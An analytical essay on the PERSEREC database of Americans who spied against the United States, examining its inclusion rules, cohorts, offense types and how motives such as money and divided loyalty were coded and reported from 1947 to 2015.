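# Ideology and Divided Loyalty as Motives of American Spies since the Cold War

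## The PERSEREC database of American spies

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Department of Defense, studies how the government decides whom to trust with secrets. Since the late 1980s, its staff have kept a database of American citizens who spied, or tried to spy, against the United States. PERSEREC published four unclassified reports from the database between 1992 and 2017. Much of the debate about why Americans spy, and whether loyalty to another country or cause has replaced money as the usual motive since the Cold War, draws on these figures. The database contains few cases and its rules for inclusion have changed, so the figures depend heavily on who was included and how they were selected.

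*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers PERSEREC's origins and its latest findings. In 1985 the authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage, a record for one year. Among them was John Walker, a Navy radioman who worked with codes and had been betraying the Navy for 20 years with a small ring of accomplices. A commission under General Richard Stilwell then reviewed the Defense Department's security practices. It found very little research on espionage or personnel vetting to guide its work, and recommended that the department fund some. PERSEREC opened in 1986.

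The first report came six years later. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, covered 117 people and the years 1945 to 1990. They compared them by trait: military against civilian, volunteers against recruits, people caught at the first attempt against people who managed to pass something. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, used much the same scheme for 150 people but moved the starting point to 1947, the year of the Truman Doctrine, the Marshall Plan and the National Security Act. They wanted a database of Cold War cases, so they put the spies of the Second World War, atomic spies included, into a separate one. (They made an exception for Norman Rees, who began passing oil-industry secrets to the Soviets in 1942 and kept at it for some three decades.)

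*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008) raised the count to 173 and switched from comparing spies by trait to comparing them by period, to see what changed after the Soviet Union fell. Herbig's 2017 report kept that layout, raised the total to 209 and included a wider range of offenses. Of the 36 people added, 30 belong to the group that began spying in 1990 or later, which grew from 37 to 67. The two earlier groups barely changed, so the 2008 and 2017 reports describe nearly the same set of Cold War spies but rather different sets of recent ones.

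### Who gets counted

PERSEREC counts only US citizens because it studies betrayals of trust by people who owe the country allegiance. Its database lists Benjamin Bishop, a defense contractor in Hawaii who gave secrets to his lover, a Chinese graduate student, but it does not list her. The figures can include naturalized Americans but not foreign nationals who live and work in the United States.

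A citizen can enter under any of five criteria:

1. A court convicted the person of espionage, or of conspiring or attempting to commit it, or the person admitted intending to.
2. The government prosecuted the person for espionage, but he or she committed suicide before the trial or sentencing was over.
3. Clear evidence of espionage existed, but nobody prosecuted. The person may have defected or died early in the investigation, or the government may have settled for immunity, retirement, an exchange or a military discharge.
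4. Clear evidence existed and prosecutors began with espionage-related charges, but a plea bargain left them pursuing some other offense, such as mishandling classified information.
5. Prosecutors charged the person with acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign power, and evidence exists that he or she collected information and passed it to that power, or meant to.

The database can thus include people never convicted of spying. Herbig and Wiskoff listed 114 people under the first of the four criteria then in use, four under the second, 14 under the third and 18 under the fourth. About a quarter of the 150 were therefore included under one of the other three criteria. An example from the next report is Katrina Leung, an FBI source on China who also passed information to China. A judge dismissed the case against her in 2005 because of the prosecutors' conduct, and she pleaded guilty only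 to lying to the FBI and to tax evasion.

This breadth is defensible because prosecutors accept lesser pleas in espionage cases when they want the spy's cooperation, lack the evidence of intent that the statutes require, or would rather not discuss secrets in open court. A list of espionage convictions would therefore omit some serious spies for reasons unrelated to what they did. But the broader definition requires someone at PERSEREC to judge what counts as "clear evidence". Herbig and Wiskoff left out people who had broken security rules with no sign that they meant to spy, and they conceded that it is hard to be certain afterwards what a person intended.

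Herbig added the fifth criterion in 2008 because prosecutors were increasingly charging people with acting as unregistered foreign agents, an offense that requires less proof of the defendant's state of mind than espionage does.

### Three cohorts

Since 2008 the reports have divided spies into three cohorts by when they began spying, regardless of when they were arrested: 1947 to 1979, 1980 to 1989, and 1990 onward. In the 2017 count, these cohorts contain 68, 74 and 67 people. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 until 1994, belongs to the 1980s cohort even though he continued for years after the Cold War ended. Herbig reasons that the circumstances of a period influence a person's decision to start spying. She chose 1990 as the dividing line because it falls within the Soviet Union's slow collapse, between the opening of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 and the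 dissolution of the state in December 1991.

PERSEREC treats the 1980s as a separate cohort because the decade was unusual. More Americans began spying in those ten years than in the previous 33, and they differed from earlier spies. In the 2017 figures, 56% were under 30 when they started. Nearly half were in the military, and of those more than a quarter held one of the three lowest enlisted ranks, compared with 9% in the earlier cohort. Many were also unsuccessful. Edward Buchanan admitted that he had joined the Air Force planning to sell classified information, and the authorities caught him before he received his clearance. Herbig and Wiskoff suggested renaming the "decade of the spy" the "decade of the unsuccessful spy". They found that 39 people had been intercepted before they could pass anything in more than half a century, and that about three-quarters of them were from the 1980s.

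It is less clear why so many failed. Herbig's 2008 report attributes the failures to youth and inexperience, but Wood and Wiskoff thought it equally likely that counterintelligence officers had become better at catching beginners. Comparing recent spies only with those of the 1980s mostly means comparing middle-aged civilians with young servicemen. Of the spies who began in 1990 or later, 76% were civilians and half were 40 or older, so the earliest cohort is often the fairer baseline.

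None of the cohorts is large. In 2008, the latest group had 37 people, so one person more or less shifted a percentage by almost three points. Herbig therefore uses only simple counts.

### Five kinds of offense

Most people who hear the word espionage think of someone with access to secrets handing them to a foreign government. Herbig's 2017 report labels this classic espionage and sets four other offenses beside it:

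- **Leaks**: giving controlled official information, almost always classified, to the press or to others with no authority to receive it.
- **Acting as an agent of a foreign government**: secretly gathering information or advocating for a foreign power without registering with the Attorney General. The information need not be classified.
- **Export control violations**: selling or sending abroad weapons and technologies on the government's controlled lists, again whether classified or not.
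- **Economic espionage**: stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent, a federal crime since the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

Herbig assigned people to these types mainly by their charges and convictions, though she also considered what they had reportedly done. One person can fall under two types.

| Type of offense | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74) | 1990–2015 (67) |
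|---|---|---|---|
| Classic only | 56 | 68 | 42 |
| Classic and leak | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Classic and foreign agent | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Classic and export control | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Foreign agent only | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Export control only | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Export control and foreign agent | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Economic and foreign agent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All with a classic element** | **64 (94%)** | **70 (95%)** | **52 (78%)** |

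The share of classic espionage, then, held at 94% and 95% through the Cold War and dropped to 78% afterwards. Fifteen people account for the whole of the non-classic remainder in the last cohort: eleven foreign agents and four export violators. The leakers do not contribute to the drop at all, since Herbig counted each of them as a classic case too. This is debatable, given that they gave their secrets to other Americans. Without those seven the classic share would be 67%. (Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency contractor who fled abroad after leaking its files, appears in Herbig's discussion but not in her 67.)

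Herbig attributes the change largely to the authorities, who began to treat more kinds of conduct as espionage. Leak prosecutions had been rare before 2009, and at least a dozen followed under President Obama's Justice Department. Some of the foreign-agent cases came from intelligence documents that American forces recovered in Iraq. The 78% figure therefore partly reflects what prosecutors chose to pursue, and prosecuting more kinds of conduct may change the mix of motives as well as the mix of charges.

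The database classifies only one of its 209 cases as economic espionage. Because it groups people by when they started spying, this person is in the 1947–1979 cohort, even though Congress did not pass the law against economic espionage until 1996. Herbig discusses the offense at length and regards it as a serious and growing threat, but one case provides almost no data on the theft of company secrets.

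As the range of offenses broadened, the share of people who held no security clearance when they began spying rose from 18% in the first cohort to 28% in the second and 43% in the third. A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Of the 62 people across all three cohorts who started without one, a third worked through an accomplice who had access, and about a quarter passed information that was not classified.

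### What press and court records miss

PERSEREC's staff built the database mostly from newspapers, magazines, biographies and published case histories, along with court papers such as affidavits where they could get them. Over the years, several coders used a codebook to turn this material into variables, including those for motive. The staff checked classified investigative files for some gaps, but the information they used was almost entirely unclassified. The database is still restricted to official use, so outsiders can read the published tables and lists of names but cannot recode a case they think is coded wrongly.

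Open sources often lack details about private lives. In the latest cohort, Herbig could not establish the education of 27 of the 67 people, 13 of whom were naturalized citizens who may have gone to school abroad. For drug use, heavy drinking and relatives abroad, Herbig and Wiskoff recorded a "yes" only where a source was definite. The 2008 tables on foreign ties combine "no" and "unknown" in a single row. These counts are therefore minimums, and they depend on what reporters found interesting. An obscure airman of 1962 may have had as many foreign relatives as a defendant whose family made the news, yet have none recorded in the database.

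The bigger gap in the database is the spies it omits altogether. Some escaped detection. Others appear only in classified government records, and how many cases became public has depended heavily on policy. From 1954 until President Ford ended the arrangement in 1976, a secret agreement with the Justice Department let the CIA decide whether to refer employees suspected of crimes, including espionage, for investigation. During that time officials generally preferred to remove a spy quietly, since a trial might expose the secrets at issue. Of the 22 people in the database whom the government prosecuted between 1950 and 1965, only five were civilians from the State Department or the National Security Agency, and most of the rest came from military settings. Given the preference for quiet removal, these figures are not good evidence that civilian officials of the time were more loyal.

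US policy shifted toward prosecuting spies in the late 1970s. Griffin Bell, President Carter's Attorney General, argued that the government could try spies without exposing secrets, and two new laws made this easier. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a special court to approve wiretaps in intelligence cases, and the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 let judges protect classified evidence at trial. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of the threefold rise in publicly known cases during the 1980s to these changes. It is impossible to tell from the database how much of the rise came from an increase in spying.

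The database also misses spies whose cases have not yet become public. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student in Washington. She went on to work for several US government agencies and introduced the Cubans to Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba. The government unsealed the indictment against Velazquez only in 2013, so she first appears in the fourth report, three decades after she started. Anyone who began in 2005 and has been as careful is not in the database yet, so the most recent cohort probably leans toward people who were caught quickly.

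## What counts as a motive, and what counts as divided loyalty

PERSEREC's coders sort the reasons for spying into seven motives, most of which Herbig defines in her 2017 report:

- Money, whether the person needed it or simply wanted it.
- Divided loyalties, a commitment to another country or cause.
- Disgruntlement, meaning resentment, disappointment or a feeling of betrayal, usually over treatment at work.
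- Ingratiation, the wish to win a particular person's favor. That person may be a lover, a relative or the handler, the intelligence officer who manages the spy.
- Coercion, such as blackmail or threats against relatives abroad.
- Thrills, the excitement of danger or of beating the system.
- Recognition, the wish to have one's talents noticed and rewarded. This can mean a promotion, or just the satisfaction of advising someone powerful.

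Many offenders have several of these motives at once. In such cases the coders chose a primary motive and, where the evidence allowed, a secondary and a tertiary one. If they found only one motive, they recorded it as the sole motive. A strong motive is one coded as sole or primary. In 2008 Herbig also mentioned "continuing" motives, which were absent at the start but kept a person spying later.

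Herbig's 2017 report tallies this coding in two ways. The first counts each person once, under his or her strong motive, and leaves out any others. The second counts every motive equally, whatever its rank, so a person with three motives appears three times.

The ranking matters more for recent spies than for earlier ones. Coders found several motives in 24 of the 68 people who began before 1980, 40 of the 74 who began in the 1980s, and 45 of the 67 who began in 1990 or later. Some of this rise may come from fuller reporting, but for two-thirds of the most recent group, the strong motive depends on how a coder ranked several motives.

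Herbig calls that ordering subjective because the coders interviewed nobody. She prefers evidence from the time of the crime to explanations spies give after their arrest, when they tend to describe their intentions generously. For some spies, though, the later explanation is the only evidence available.

### Kuo and Bergersen

Tai-Shen Kuo came to Louisiana from Taiwan in 1972 on a tennis scholarship. He became an American citizen and opened a tennis club, a restaurant and a furniture-importing business. From the late 1980s he also did business in China, where he became friendly with a man who worked for the Chinese government. This man encouraged Kuo to find out what American officials were thinking about China and Taiwan, and Kuo looked for friends with government jobs who could tell him.

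One of them was Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon analyst who worked on foreign arms sales. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas, covered his gambling, and raised the prospect of a partnership in a defense consulting firm. A hidden FBI camera filmed Kuo putting a bundle of bills into Bergersen's shirt pocket in return for a look at a classified report. Kuo told Bergersen that the information would go to Taiwan, but it went to China. Intelligence officers call this kind of deception a false flag.

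Herbig ranks Kuo's motives as money, then divided loyalties toward China, then thrills. She ranks Bergersen's as money, then a desire to win favor with his generous friend, then recognition, though she adds that the last two may have mattered equally. Bergersen denied in court that he had done it for money and blamed his drinking and gambling.

Money is a reasonable first explanation for both men, and Bergersen was filmed receiving it. Kuo's second motive, loyalty to China, is harder to establish. He had an office in Beijing, powerful acquaintances there and a long friendship with his handler, but a businessman interested only in profit could have had all of these. He also came from Taiwan and was passing China secrets about Taiwan's defenses, so any loyalty he felt was not simply to his birthplace.

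In the 2017 count, money is the strong motive for 25 people who began spying in 1990 or later, and divided loyalties for 24. Kuo is one of the 25. If a coder had ranked his loyalty to China above his interest in money, the two totals would have been reversed.

### What the money stood for

People who have interviewed spies object that money is often only the most visible motive. Charney (2010), in *True Psychology of the Insider Spy*, drew on his work with three men whose defense teams had brought him in as a consulting psychiatrist. According to Reeves (2014), they were Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts of the FBI and Brian Regan of Air Force intelligence, and Charney saw them for two hours a week over a year. All three had wanted money, but Charney concluded that the underlying motive was usually a fear of failure, particularly in men. He put it more strongly in CBS News' *Insider threat expert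 David Charney on why people spy*, describing an "intolerable sense of personal failure" that coincides with other troubles in the person's life.

Thompson, a researcher who also interviewed convicted spies, argues in a 2014 study that Herbig summarizes that what money means to a person, such as status or social power, can motivate him as much as debt or greed. His example is Aldrich Ames, who started spying to get $50,000 for his debts but later explained that he had cared about what the money showed about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." Thompson says other spies simply need cash and are bad at waiting or planning.

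*Psychology of Espionage*, a CIA study, gives a spy's stated motive less weight than the spy's personality and an acute personal crisis. The personality often includes thrill-seeking, a sense of entitlement or a desire for control. During the crisis, spying seems like the solution to a problem or the only escape from it.

This objection has some merit. Regan asked Saddam Hussein for $13 million and owed more than $50,000 on his credit cards, but he also complained in his letters that his Air Force pension was paltry while film stars and athletes made millions. Pitts took $200,000 from the Soviets and told a reporter that he had wanted to hurt the FBI. In 2008 Herbig used Pitts as her example of disgruntlement, but in 2017 she described him as one of three spies who wanted money. Both descriptions fit the facts of his case, which makes his motive hard to classify.

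Still, Charney's evidence comes from three men who talked after their arrest. Herbig thinks spies are least reliable about their motives at that point, and a sense of failure is a more sympathetic reason than greed. The coders' evidence is shallow, but it covers 209 people, 68 of whom reportedly had trouble with debt. Many of the money problems were real, though they may also have meant something more to the people who had them.

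"Money" in these tables seems best read as what the spy was trying to get. That is enough for counting cases, but it does not explain why one indebted officer sells secrets when thousands of others take out a loan. Loyalty should be read with the same caution, because a person who feels like a failure might find relief in being important to a foreign government and would probably describe this afterwards as principle. Charney's three subjects cannot settle the matter, since none of them spied for a cause.

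### What divided loyalties combines

Most popular accounts of spying use a shorter list of motives than PERSEREC's. It is known as MICE, for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the list to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. MICE covers people who believe in a cause, but it has no obvious category for a person who simply wants to help the country he grew up in. PERSEREC's scheme puts both in the same category.

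In 2017 Herbig defined divided loyalties as a commitment to another country or cause that citizens "put before the United States". She included helping other nations and supporting terrorist groups or systems such as Communism. Her 2008 definition was looser, requiring only that the person act on a foreign allegiance held "in addition to or in preference to" allegiance to the United States.

Read strictly, the 2017 wording would exclude a spy who felt equally loyal to two countries. But Herbig counts such people, and later in the same report she describes divided loyalties as allegiance to more than one country, cause or group. This looser definition better describes who is in the category.

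Newspapers described the category differently as soon as the 2008 report appeared. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, which summarizes a New York Times article, reports a rise in loyalty that was "patriotic, as opposed to ideological". The Washington Times (2008) described the same people as motivated by "ideology or allegiance to a foreign power or cause", which matches Herbig's definition. The claim about patriotic loyalty covers only one part of the category, and the published totals cannot support it.

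The cases that Herbig uses as illustrations show how different the parts are.

**Attachment to a nation.** Robert Kim was a naturalized citizen who worked as a civilian computer specialist at the Office of Naval Intelligence. In 1996 the FBI arrested him for passing classified documents to a South Korean naval attaché. Kim had many ties to South Korea, and people there raised money to pay him a salary for each year he spent in prison. His case is about as clear an example of attachment to a homeland as the database offers, although he and his brother also planned to reverse-engineer a military computer system and sell it to the South Korean government.

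Ben-Ami Kadish felt a similar attachment, but he was a citizen by birth. He was born in Connecticut, moved to British Palestine at age four, and later fought for Israel's independence. He also served in the American military during the Second World War. As an engineer at an Army arsenal in New Jersey, he lent an Israeli official about 150 documents to photograph between 1979 and 1985, and took no money for them. "I thought I was helping the state of Israel without harming the United States," he told the judge. Where Kadish grew up was the most relevant fact about him, and his place of birth alone doesn't reveal it.

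Leandro Aragoncillo is a more awkward case. He was a Marine from the Philippines who worked in the Vice President's office. In 2000 an associate of Joseph Estrada, the Philippine president, asked him for American intelligence that might save Estrada's presidency, and prosecutors said the appeal was to his "Filipino patriotism". Aragoncillo went on helping after Estrada fell, and ended up supplying a group that wanted to overthrow the new president. He was thus loyal to the Philippines as he saw it while working against its government. (He also enjoyed dealing with powerful politicians.)

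**Political ideology.** Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades without pay. Herbig attributes this to their belief in the Cuban revolution and the Communist government it produced. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's Cuba analyst, came from a Puerto Rican family and spied for Cuba for at least 16 years. At her sentencing she called American policy toward Cuba "cruel and unfair" and said she had felt morally obliged to help the island defend itself.

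These three did talk about helping Cuba, so the line between nation and ideology is somewhat blurred. One way to draw it is to ask whether their loyalty would have survived if a capitalist government had replaced Cuba's. Aragoncillo's attachment to the Philippines survived a change of government. The Myerses' attachment to Cuba presumably would not have, because the revolution was what they admired. Montes's case is less certain, but her complaint was about American policy, and her coworkers had noticed her scorn for how Washington treated other socialist governments in Latin America too.

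**A transnational movement.** Hassan Abujihaad grew up in California as Paul Hall, joined the Navy at 19 and converted to Islam. While serving on a destroyer, he wrote admiringly to a London-based website that promoted violent jihad. In 2008 a jury convicted him of disclosing classified information and of giving material support to terrorists. Appendix B of the 2017 report, which lists all 209 spies, gives Al Qaeda as the recipient of the information. Abujihaad had no ancestral tie to Al Qaeda, which is not a nation.

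**Concern for a country with no ancestral link.** Frederick Hamilton, who worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency at the American embassy in Peru, gave Ecuadorian officials secret reports on Peru's military because he believed this would prevent a war between the two countries. Herbig says he was also susceptible to flattery. In 2008 she used him as an example of divided loyalties in someone without relatives or business connections abroad. Hamilton doesn't fit that category well, because he was worried about peace between two countries and there is little sign that he ranked either of them above the United States.

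Herbig mentioned Hamilton and Abujihaad again in 2017, this time in a list of people who spied to ingratiate themselves with someone. Each man may simply have had both motives, but the two are still easy to confuse, since nearly everyone in either group said they had been trying to help.

Kim, Kadish and Aragoncillo were nationalists in the sense that they acted from attachment to a nation. Kuo may have been one in part, but the Myerses, Montes, Abujihaad and Hamilton were not.

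### Why the difference matters for prediction

Attachment to a nation usually grows out of a person's life, through childhood, family, language or military service. It tends to last, and it indicates who the recipient would be. A security officer who knew that Kim had strong ties to South Korea could at least have guessed which country he might help. (Most people with such ties never spy for anyone, so the guess would say very little about whether he would.)

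Ideological commitment can appear in people with no foreign background, and it can appear late. Examples include Abujihaad and Ryan Anderson, a National Guardsman from Washington State who converted to Islam in college and later offered Al Qaeda information on how to kill American tank crews. Anderson's fellow Guardsmen had been concerned enough to report him to their drill sergeant. Montes's colleagues had also raised concerns, but security officials looked into them and decided in her favor. In both cases, the warning signs were things the person said and did, which a check for relatives abroad would have missed.

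The two kinds of loyalty also respond to different events. The appeal of Communism depends on how Communist governments and movements are doing, and support for Al Qaeda could only become a motive once Al Qaeda existed. Loyalty to South Korea or Israel doesn't depend on either, so a forecast can be right about one kind of loyalty and wrong about the other.

Hamilton's case suggests a third pattern, in which the person's job creates the motive. He was in Lima, had the reports, and thought he could stop a war. His ancestry and general politics would have predicted his motive poorly compared with his posting and access.

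A rise in divided loyalties could come from any of these sources. If it came mostly from ideology, ties to a particular country would be the wrong thing to look for. If it came mostly from attachment to a nation, such ties would be more relevant, though still weak evidence about any individual. Telling which it was would require sorting the recent cases by kind of loyalty.

### Sorting the recent cases

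The published data do not allow this. Appendix B lists each person's affiliation, the dates when the spying began and when the arrest came, whether the person volunteered or was recruited, and the actual or attempted recipient. It does not list motive or citizenship. The recipient is the only column that bears on loyalty, and for the 67 people who began in 1990 or later it gives the following counts:

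| Actual or attempted recipient | People |
|---|---|
| China alone | 13 |
| Soviet Union or Russia | 8 |
| Cuba | 7 |
| Another single country | 22 |
| Several countries | 4 |
| Al Qaeda | 4 |
| Recipients within the United States | 7 |
| Unknown | 2 |

Fifty-four of the 67 thus passed or offered information to at least one foreign country, but this is weak evidence of how many of them cared about that country. Bergersen is among the 13 listed under China, but he thought he was helping Taiwan. Nathaniel Nicholson is listed under Russia because he was helping his father, an imprisoned CIA officer who had sold secrets to the Russians. Regan is listed under Libya, Iraq and China, probably because he was looking for a buyer.

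The Al Qaeda row doesn't reliably indicate motive either. Besides Abujihaad and Anderson, it includes Timothy Smith, a civilian seaman who stole computer disks from a Navy supply ship. Smith told investigators that he wanted revenge on shipmates who had mistreated him, and that he might sell the disks to terrorists over the internet. Neither statement suggests he believed in Al Qaeda's cause.

Knowing that someone spied for Cuba is not enough to separate loyalty to a nation from loyalty to an ideology, because Cuba is both a homeland and a Communist state. A separate variable in the 2008 report helps a little. Herbig found that 17 of the 37 people then in the recent cohort had shown allegiance to another country or cause. For five of them the cause was Communism, and all five had spied for Cuba or North Korea. The other 12 could include both nationalists and supporters of terrorist groups,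 and Herbig did not divide them further. She also warned that observers could differ on these judgments.

Some of the best-known examples of divided loyalties come from before the period in which the motive became more common, so they are no evidence of what kind of loyalty increased. Kadish began in 1979, and Appendix B gives 1980 for Montes and both Myerses. The date for Montes looks too early, since according to Herbig's 2008 account, Cuba recruited her in 1984, but she belongs to the 1980s cohort either way.

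In the 2017 count, 30 of the 67 recent offenders had divided loyalties among their motives, so no more than 30 could have been foreign nationalists on the coders' reading. Kim and Aragoncillo clearly were, and Kuo was too if the coders were right about his second motive. On that reading, the number is between three and 30, which is far too wide a range to show that nationalism drove the change.

### The nationalist insider

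"Divided loyalties" is too broad a term for predicting whom a person might help, so a narrower one is useful. A nationalist insider is an employee who misuses their access to benefit a nation they identify with, whether foreign or American.

The important part of this definition is the spy's purpose. A spy who would have sold the same files to any government at the same price is not a nationalist insider, even if the buyer was the country of his birth. Nor is someone like Montes, if what she supported was a political cause. A nationalist insider need not hold extreme views, and need not have been born or have ancestors in the country he helps. Kuo's courier, Yu Xin Kang, also falls outside the definition. She was a Chinese citizen and intelligence officer doing her job, with no position of trust in the US government to misuse, and Herbig remarks that her loyalties were not divided at all.

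Many cases will involve mixed motives. Aragoncillo had both patriotism and ambition, and Kim had his computer scheme. It seems reasonable to use "divided loyalty" without qualification only when attachment to the other country is the strongest motive, and to say "partly" for someone like Kuo.

PERSEREC's category excludes Americans who act for the United States, since it requires a commitment to some other country or cause. This makes sense for a database about betrayal of the US government, where loyalty to the country and loyalty to the employer usually coincide, but not always. Gary Maziarz, a Marine, gave classified intelligence to members of a Los Angeles County counterterrorism group who had no clearance to see it. Herbig lists him among those who spied to ingratiate themselves and says he was trying to help the group. If he did it to protect the country from attack, he was an American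 nationalist insider as well.

Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon specialist on Iran, is a less certain example. He thought the National Security Council was not taking the threat from Iran seriously enough, and he gave classified information to Israeli contacts and pro-Israel lobbyists, hoping they would influence the council. Appendix B lists Israel as the recipient. Franklin may have believed he was correcting American policy for America's sake, though he also wanted a job at the council and asked one of the lobbyists to recommend him.

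In a private company, the employer and the nation are separate. An American engineer who secretly gives his firm's designs to a US agency, because he thinks the country needs them and management is being slow, has betrayed his employer out of patriotism. He has not committed economic espionage, which requires a foreign beneficiary, and a search for foreign ties would not find him. But from the company's point of view, he has done much the same thing as a colleague who sends the designs to Seoul or Beijing. Anyone using a definition that covered only the colleague would be assuming that national loyalty is dangerous only when it is foreign.

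## Whether money gave way to divided loyalty

In the summary of her 2008 PERSEREC report, Herbig wrote that divided loyalties had been the sole motive of fewer than 20% of American spies in each Cold War cohort, but that since 1990 "57% of Americans were motivated solely by divided loyalties". The share who spied only for money fell from 74% in the 1980s to 7% since 1990. Read literally, these figures mean that most recent spies acted from loyalty alone and hardly any acted for money alone.

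That reading is wrong because the 57% covers only the recent spies who had a single motive. The coders found a single motive for 14 of the 37 spies who began in 1990 or later, and eight of those 14 had divided loyalties. The other 23 had several motives. Those eight are 22% of all 37. The 7% for money is one person out of the same 14. Herbig explains the denominator in a footnote to her table of motives, and her summary mentions that the 7% is one individual, but the sentence that gives the 57% doesn't mention the denominator.

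Fourteen people are also too few to give a precise percentage. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from about 33% to 79%. The 14 may not be typical either, since they may be recorded as having a "sole" motive partly because the press covered their cases thinly.

A person's strong motive (their only one, or the one ranked first) is a better measure because it covers everybody. On this measure, divided loyalties still led in 2008, with 17 of the 37 people, followed by money with 10, disgruntlement with six and ingratiation with four. Herbig's broader point that loyalty had overtaken money was therefore correct for the cases she had.

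Loyalty's lead was fragile, though. It came entirely from the people with one motive, which was loyalty for eight of them and money for one. Among the 23 with several motives, money and loyalty each ranked first for nine people. If the two motives had been equally common, a gap of seven or more among the 27 people whose only or main motive was money or loyalty would still have appeared about one time in four.

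Herbig could have accurately reported that 20 of the 37 people, or 54%, had divided loyalties as a motive, whether or not it was their main one. That would have been nearly as striking as the original claim.

### The larger count of 2017

By 2017 the recent cohort had grown to 67 people. Herbig's tables for that year give these strong motives:

| Strong motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74) | 1990–2015 (67) |
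|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (64%) | 25 (37%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (36%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (18%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

(Some of Herbig's own percentages are a point lower, apparently because she added figures she had already rounded.)

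In the last column, money is ahead of divided loyalty by one person. With so few cases, the true gap could be about 20 percentage points in either direction, so it makes little sense to call either motive more common.

Of the 67 people in the new data, 22 had a sole motive, which was divided loyalties for nine and money for seven. Calculated on the same basis as the 2008 headline figures, the share acting from divided loyalties would fall from 57% to 41%, and the share acting for money would rise from 7% to 32%.

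Herbig did not repeat that calculation in her 2017 summary. She wrote that in the recent cohort "money was a motive for 28%", down from 41% in the first cohort and 45% in the second, and that divided loyalties came next at 22%. The 28% and 22% are easy to misread because they are percentages of the motives recorded, not of the spies. Coders recorded 134 motives for the 67 people, an average of two each, and 37 of the 134 were money. Each motive could be counted only once per person, so money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people, or 55%. Divided loyalties were a motive for 30, or 45%.

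Converting all of Herbig's counts to shares of people gives the following:

| Motive of any rank | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74) | 1990–2015 (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |
| Divided loyalties | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) |
| Disgruntlement | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) |
| Ingratiation | 6 (9%) | 12 (16%) | 22 (33%) |
| Coercion | 7 (10%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |
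| Thrills | 10 (15%) | 10 (14%) | 5 (7%) |
| Recognition | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (27%) |

Counting motives rather than people changes both how common money appears and how much it declined. Between the first cohort and the last, money's share of all motives fell by 13 percentage points, but the share of people motivated by money fell by only five. The two differ because the average number of motives per person rose from about 1.5 to 2, which made each motive a smaller share of the total.

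Herbig's way of counting has some merit. If recent spies have longer lists of motives only because reporters learned more about them, then counting people exaggerates every motive in the last cohort, including money. Counting only each person's strong motive avoids this problem, since each person has exactly one. By that measure, money fell by seven points from the first cohort to the last, which is still a small change.

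The description "from money to loyalty" also looks incomplete given the second table. Ingratiation rose from six people to 22 and recognition from two to 18, both larger increases than that for divided loyalties, which rose from 17 to 30. Neither ingratiation nor recognition often ranks first, but the coders judged recent spies much more likely than those of the early Cold War to want to please someone or to have their talents noticed, in addition to their other motives.

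### What changed between the two reports

The recent cohort gained 30 people between the reports, and the strong motives changed as follows:

| Strong motive, recent cohort | 2008 (37 people) | 2017 (67) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| Divided loyalties | 17 | 24 | +7 |
| Disgruntlement | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Ingratiation | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Money accounted for half of the net increase and divided loyalties for less than a quarter. This is close to the mix in the 1947–1979 cohort. In 2008 Herbig suggested that the shift toward divided loyalty might be accelerating, based on 11 people who had begun spying since 2000. The cases PERSEREC added afterwards did not continue that pattern.

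These are net changes, so they do not necessarily represent 30 new people. In the recent cohort, the number of people motivated only by disgruntlement fell from three to two, even though the cohort nearly doubled. In the 1980s cohort, the number motivated only by divided loyalties fell from four to three. Adding cases cannot lower these counts, so at least a few old cases were recoded, moved to another cohort or removed. The published tables do not link motives to names, so nobody outside PERSEREC can tell how many of the 15 extra money cases were already in the database under another motive.

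However, recoding is probably not the main explanation, because the payment records changed in the same direction, which suggests that the new cases were more mercenary. In 2008 Herbig had payment information for 27 people in the recent cohort, five of whom had been paid. In 2017 Herbig had it for 50 people, 16 of whom had been paid. Of the 23 additional people, 11 had been paid, compared with fewer than one in five before. Some of these payments may have come to light for people already in the database, but recording whether a spy took money requires much less judgment than ranking motives.

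The absence of payment is much weaker evidence about motive. The 2008 report highlighted that apparently none of the 11 people who had started spying since 2000 had been paid, but Herbig also found that five of them had sought money and failed to get it. In the 2017 data, 94 people across all three cohorts received nothing. Forty-six of them were caught before they could pass any information, and a commitment to another country or a cause kept only 24 from seeking payment.

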